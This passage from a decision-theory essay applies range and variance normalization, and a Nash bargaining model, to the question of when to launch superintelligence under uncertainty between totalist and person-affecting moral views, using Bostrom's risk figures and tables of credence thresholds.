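Between the two thresholds, the rules advise waiting ten years. The choice between range and variance normalization hardly matters, and neither does discounting. Bostrom finds that a 3 percent discount rate moves the best date for living people from eight months away to 2.6 years away, but the thresholds under range normalization move only to 28 and 84 percent.

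### Adding the option of never launching

Now suppose the list also includes never launching, which gives living people their ordinary 40 years. Assume it is worth nothing on totalism, because humanity would miss nearly all of the welfare it could have had. It ranks last on both theories, so nobody would choose it.

| Rule | Fifty-year delay if credence in the person-affecting view is below | Launch now if it is above |
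|---|---|---|
| Range normalization, with "never" on the list | 11% | 59% |
| Variance normalization, with "never" on the list | 11% | 60% |

Someone with 70 percent credence in the person-affecting view should wait ten years if "never" is not an option and launch now if it is. Adding "never" makes the person-affecting range 1.6 times as wide and the totalist range five times as wide. Differences between launch dates therefore count for less on both theories, but totalism loses more than two-thirds of its influence relative to the person-affecting view. Adding the hundred-year delay in the earlier example had the opposite effect, because that delay was terrible only for living people.

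The result depends on how valuable a world without superintelligence is under totalism. If that world is worth half as much as a successful launch, the thresholds are 20 and 74 percent. If it is worth 80 percent as much, they are 39 and 88 percent. For someone with 70 percent credence in the person-affecting view, the advice changes from launching now to waiting ten years once that world is worth more than about 38 percent of a successful launch. Two officials who agreed on the risks and benefits of every launch date could disagree about when to launch only because they assigned different values to a world without superintelligence, an option both reject.

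It is unclear whether the list of options should include never building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If he is right, a rule that counts "never" as an option misdescribes the choice.

A delay might also become permanent. Bostrom distinguishes a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, a government moratorium and an international ban. The first ends when a competitor catches up, while a tightly enforced global ban might never end. If never launching is worth nothing, a totalist should reject a ten-year delay when the chance of its becoming permanent is above 14 percent. For a two-year delay the limit is under 5 percent, because the gain in safety is smaller. Above those limits, both theories favor launching now over the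 delay, so there is no disagreement for an equal-say rule to settle.

### Choosing any date

In practice, a decision-maker could choose from more than three dates. If she can pick any date up to some limit, range normalization recommends the following delays.

| Options on the list | Delay at equal credence | Delay at 70% credence in the person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Any date within 20 years | 7.7 years | 4.1 years |
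| Any date within 50 years | 13.3 years | 7.4 years |
| Any date within 100 years | 16.3 years | 9.4 years |
| Any date within 100 years, or never | 5.8 years | 3.1 years |

The advice now changes gradually with her credence, and adding "never" shortens the delay without eliminating it. The sudden switch from ten years to none happened partly because there were so few dates to choose from.

The recommended date still depends on the range of dates considered. Extending the limit from 20 years to 100 makes the worst date much worse for living people, so each year of life they lose counts for less. The gap between the best and worst dates on the totalist view grows only slightly, because little launch risk is left after 20 years. At equal credence, extending the limit lowers the launch risk at the recommended date from 8.9 percent to 3.6 percent, even though no moral theory or fact about AI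 has changed.

Once "never" is an option, the latest date allowed hardly affects the advice, because "never" already sets the worst case for both theories. With equal credence in the two theories, the recommended delay is 5.9 years with a 20-year limit and 5.8 years with a 100-year limit. Including "never" makes the advice more stable by making it depend on the value of an outcome that nobody is proposing.

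### A two-year slowdown

Governments and developers are more likely to consider a slowdown of a year or two than one of fifty years. At a launch risk of 20 percent, each living person loses only about 2 expected years of life from a two-year delay.

If the only alternatives are to launch now or wait two years, a narrow rule follows the more credible theory. An official with 51 percent credence in the person-affecting view should therefore refuse to wait, giving up a 3.8-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival so that living people avoid losing 0.2 percent of their expected lives.

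If ten-year and fifty-year delays are also options, the loss of two years is tiny compared with the person-affecting range of 691 years. The two-year delay then beats launching now at any credence in the person-affecting view below 98.5 percent, whereas the threshold is 50 percent without the longer delays. She should choose the two-year delay if her credence is between 77 and 98.5 percent, and a longer delay if it is lower.

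An official who applies a narrow rule to AI should include the longer delays that are possible, even if she expects to reject them. Leaving them out makes a small loss to living people look like everything they have at stake.

### When the risk is higher or lower

The next table uses the same three dates and varies the launch risk and how fast it falls. It uses range normalization. Using variance normalization instead changes each threshold by less than 1.5 percentage points.

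| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Fifty-year delay if credence in the person-affecting view is below | Launch now if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 32% | 70% |
| 20% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 42% | 67% |
| 20% | 10% | 29% | 82% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 50% | 10% | 26% | Never |

When safety research is fast, a ten-year delay removes nearly all the risk, and equal-say rules choose a longer delay or an immediate launch only if one theory has much more credence than the other. When research is slow, the rules choose the date that is best under the more credible theory. For example, if research reduces the risk by 1 percent a year, the first ten years bring only 24 percent of the safety gained in fifty but use up 30 percent of the person-affecting range. If launching now carries a 50 percent risk, the ten-year delay is better than launching now under both theories.

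The advice also depends on extinction risks other than AI. Suppose these risks carry a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year, and a successful launch would end them. A fifty-year delay is then bad on both theories. The advice is to wait ten years if credence in the person-affecting view is below 44 percent, and to launch now otherwise. If the annual chance is 0.1 percent, the thresholds are 19 and 84 percent, close to those in the original example.

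Under totalism, the rescaled numbers are identical in the rows with risks of 5, 20 and 50 percent. Cutting the risk from 5 percent to 1.7 percent in ten years counts exactly as much as cutting it from 50 percent to 17 percent, although the second saves ten times as many expected future lives. A narrow rule depends on how the risk reduction is divided between the dates, but not on how large it is.

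### Waiting longer when AI is safer

This blindness can produce absurd plans when new evidence arrives. In Bostrom's model, safety tests become available once developers have a system they could launch. Researchers run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk. A policy that responds to the results, launching soon after good ones and waiting after bad ones, is better than a fixed launch date.

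A simplified case shows how equal say applies to such a policy. Suppose one perfect test will reveal whether the launch risk is 5 percent or 50 percent, which are equally likely. In both cases the risk falls by 10 percent a year. An official with 30 percent credence in the person-affecting view and 70 percent in totalism will choose among the three dates after seeing the result.

| How she rescales | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 50% | Expected years per living person | Chance of survival |
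|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately after each result | Wait 50 years | Wait 10 years | 669 | 91% |
| Once, using the average range over both results | Launch now | Wait 50 years | 879 | 97% |

Under the narrow rule, she waits five times as long for the safer system. Her plan is worse on both theories than one she could have followed by fixing the exchange rate in advance.

This happens because the rule's exchange rate between survival and years of life changes with the risk. When the risk is 5 percent, the rule treats one percentage point of survival as worth about 180 years of life for every living person. When the risk is 50 percent, the same point is worth about 10 years. She therefore gives up many years of life for a little extra safety when AI is already fairly safe, but refuses a trade that would add much more safety per year given up when AI is dangerous. Averaging the ranges first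 sets the value of a point at about 25 years in both cases.

This is the kind of dominated plan that Gustafsson described, except that the changing evidence here is about AI rather than morality. Any real decision about launching will probably involve safety tests, so this problem is a strong reason not to recompute equal say at each stage. Variance normalization leads to the same dominated plan.

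### If an AI-run future has value

The totalist case so far assumes that a failed launch means losing everything, which Barnett disputes. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that if AI systems matter morally, whether they share human preferences makes little intrinsic difference to a total utilitarian.

Let *v* again be the value of the AI-run future as a fraction of the human one. Under totalism, an option with survival chance S is worth S + *v*(1 − S). With *v* at 0.9, launching now is worth 0.98 and waiting ten years is worth 0.993. The gap is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 13 when *v* is 0.

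| Value of an AI-run future | Ten-year delay wins if credence in the person-affecting view is between | The same, with "never" on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% and 82% | 11% and 59% |
| 0.5 | 29% and 82% | 6% and 42% |
| 0.9 | 29% and 82% | 1% and 13% |
| 1 or more | Launch now at any credence above zero | Launch now at any credence above zero |

When the only options are the three dates, Barnett's argument has no effect on narrow rules unless it succeeds completely. Raising *v* from 0 to 0.9 shrinks every gap between dates on the totalist's scale by the same proportion, and rescaling reverses this. At a *v* of 1, a totalist has no reason to prefer one date over another, apart from the tiny loss from starting later, so the person-affecting view decides. Above 1, both theories favor launching now. Under these rules, someone with 80 percent credence in totalism should therefore wait fifty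 years if she thinks an AI-run future would be 99 percent as good as ours, but launch immediately if she thinks it would be 1 percent better.

Nobody can estimate the welfare of AI successors that precisely, so when a narrow rule is applied to a few launch dates, the kind of near-even guess that Barnett warned against can decide the result.

Including "never" as an option makes the rule responsive to the stakes, which it is not when the options are only dates, because the totalist range now measures how much better any launch is than none. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that an AI-run future would be exactly as good as a human one and 10 percent sure that it would contain no feeling at all. Her expected *v* is 0.9, and under the rule she should launch now if her credence in the person-affecting view is above 13 percent. Including "never" also distorted the advice about dates. Whether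 it improves the rule depends on whether a world without superintelligence is a sensible baseline, and equal say cannot settle that question.

### One decision among a thousand

Suppose an official applies the broad version of variance normalization from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* to a thousand decisions, one of which is about the pace of AI. Suppose also that only that decision has any stakes under totalism, while all thousand have equal stakes under the person-affecting view.

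Averaging over all thousand decisions divides totalism's variance by 1,000, and so its standard deviation by √1000, or about 32. Relative to the person-affecting view, totalism's value differences between the AI options therefore count 32 times as much as under the narrow rule. The fifty-year delay wins unless credence in the person-affecting view exceeds 93 percent, and launching now wins only if that credence exceeds 99.4 percent.

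Equalizing the average range restrains totalism less than equalizing the variance does. Because ranges are not squared, totalism's average falls to a thousandth of its value under the narrow rule, which makes its influence on AI 1,000 times as great. The fifty-year delay then wins at any credence in totalism above about 0.25 percent. The same factor of 1,000 applies to rules based on mean absolute differences, which avoid infinite variance more easily but restrain totalism much less in the AI case.

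This result depends mostly on the assumption that the person-affecting view has equal stakes in every decision, which Bostrom's figures make implausible. The choice among the three dates is worth up to 691 years of life to each of eight billion living people. If the other 999 decisions had a thirtieth as much at stake, each would be worth about 23 years of life to each living person, and the AI decision would still account for nearly half of the view's average variance. Ordinary decisions have far less at stake than that, so the AI decision probably dominates the person-affecting scale as well.

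Totalism's stakes may also be less concentrated than the example supposes, since decisions about pandemics or nuclear war can affect whether humanity has a future. Totalism's influence, compared with the narrow rule, depends on the share of each theory's average variance that comes from the AI decision. It equals the square root of the ratio of totalism's share to the other theory's.

| AI decision's share of person-affecting variance | Its share of totalist variance | Totalism's influence compared with the narrow rule | Fifty-year delay if credence in the person-affecting view is below | Launch now if it is above |
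|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 32 times | 93% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 100% | 3.2 times | 58% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% | Equal | 30% | 83% |
| 100% | 10% | About a third | 12% | 61% |

The third row seems closer to the truth than the first for anyone who accepts that people could live 1,400 years. But someone who expects AI to benefit living people only modestly would move toward the first row, and totalism would have more influence over her decision. The less she expects living people to gain, the longer the delay the broad version recommends, because a view with less at stake in a decision should have less say in it.

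Setting up such a rule requires judging how often decisions about extinction come up and how much living people have at stake in everything else. Those judgments are hard, but they concern facts about the world, unlike the choice of whether to list an option that no one wants.

### What a parliament would choose

Bostrom's remark about a caucus suggests comparing these results with the outcome of a bargain. Suppose delegates for the two theories can agree on any launch date within 50 years. If they fail to agree, a lottery picks one side's favorite date, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the seats. The person-affecting delegates want to launch in eight months, and the totalists want to launch in 50 years.

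With equal seats, the Nash bargaining solution is to launch after about 14 years. If the person-affecting delegates have 70 percent of the seats, it is about 7.6 years. Range normalization gives similar dates for the same seat shares, 13.3 and 7.4 years. Adding "never" as an option changes the range-normalized date but not the Nash date, because neither side would pick "never" and so the lottery never selects it. Extending the limit to 100 years does move the Nash date, from 14 years to about 16 at equal seats, because the totalists' favorite date moves with the limit.

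A parliament could also include views on which more matters than the length and number of lives, such as Haggstrom's demand for majority consent. Suppose someone has 10 percent credence in a view on which launching now is wrong because it lacks that consent, while either delay would leave enough time to obtain it. Under range normalization with three dates, launching now scores 0 on this view and both delays score 1.

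She should now launch immediately only if the person-affecting view has more than 96 percent of her remaining credence, instead of 82 percent. A small credence in consent has a large effect because the view puts launching now at the bottom of its range and every other option at the top, just as the absolutist's rule against lying did with lying in Sophie's case. It has no effect on the choice between ten years and fifty. If delay would not bring a vote any closer, the view would rank all three launches equally low and would not affect her decision, even though each launch would still go ahead without consent.
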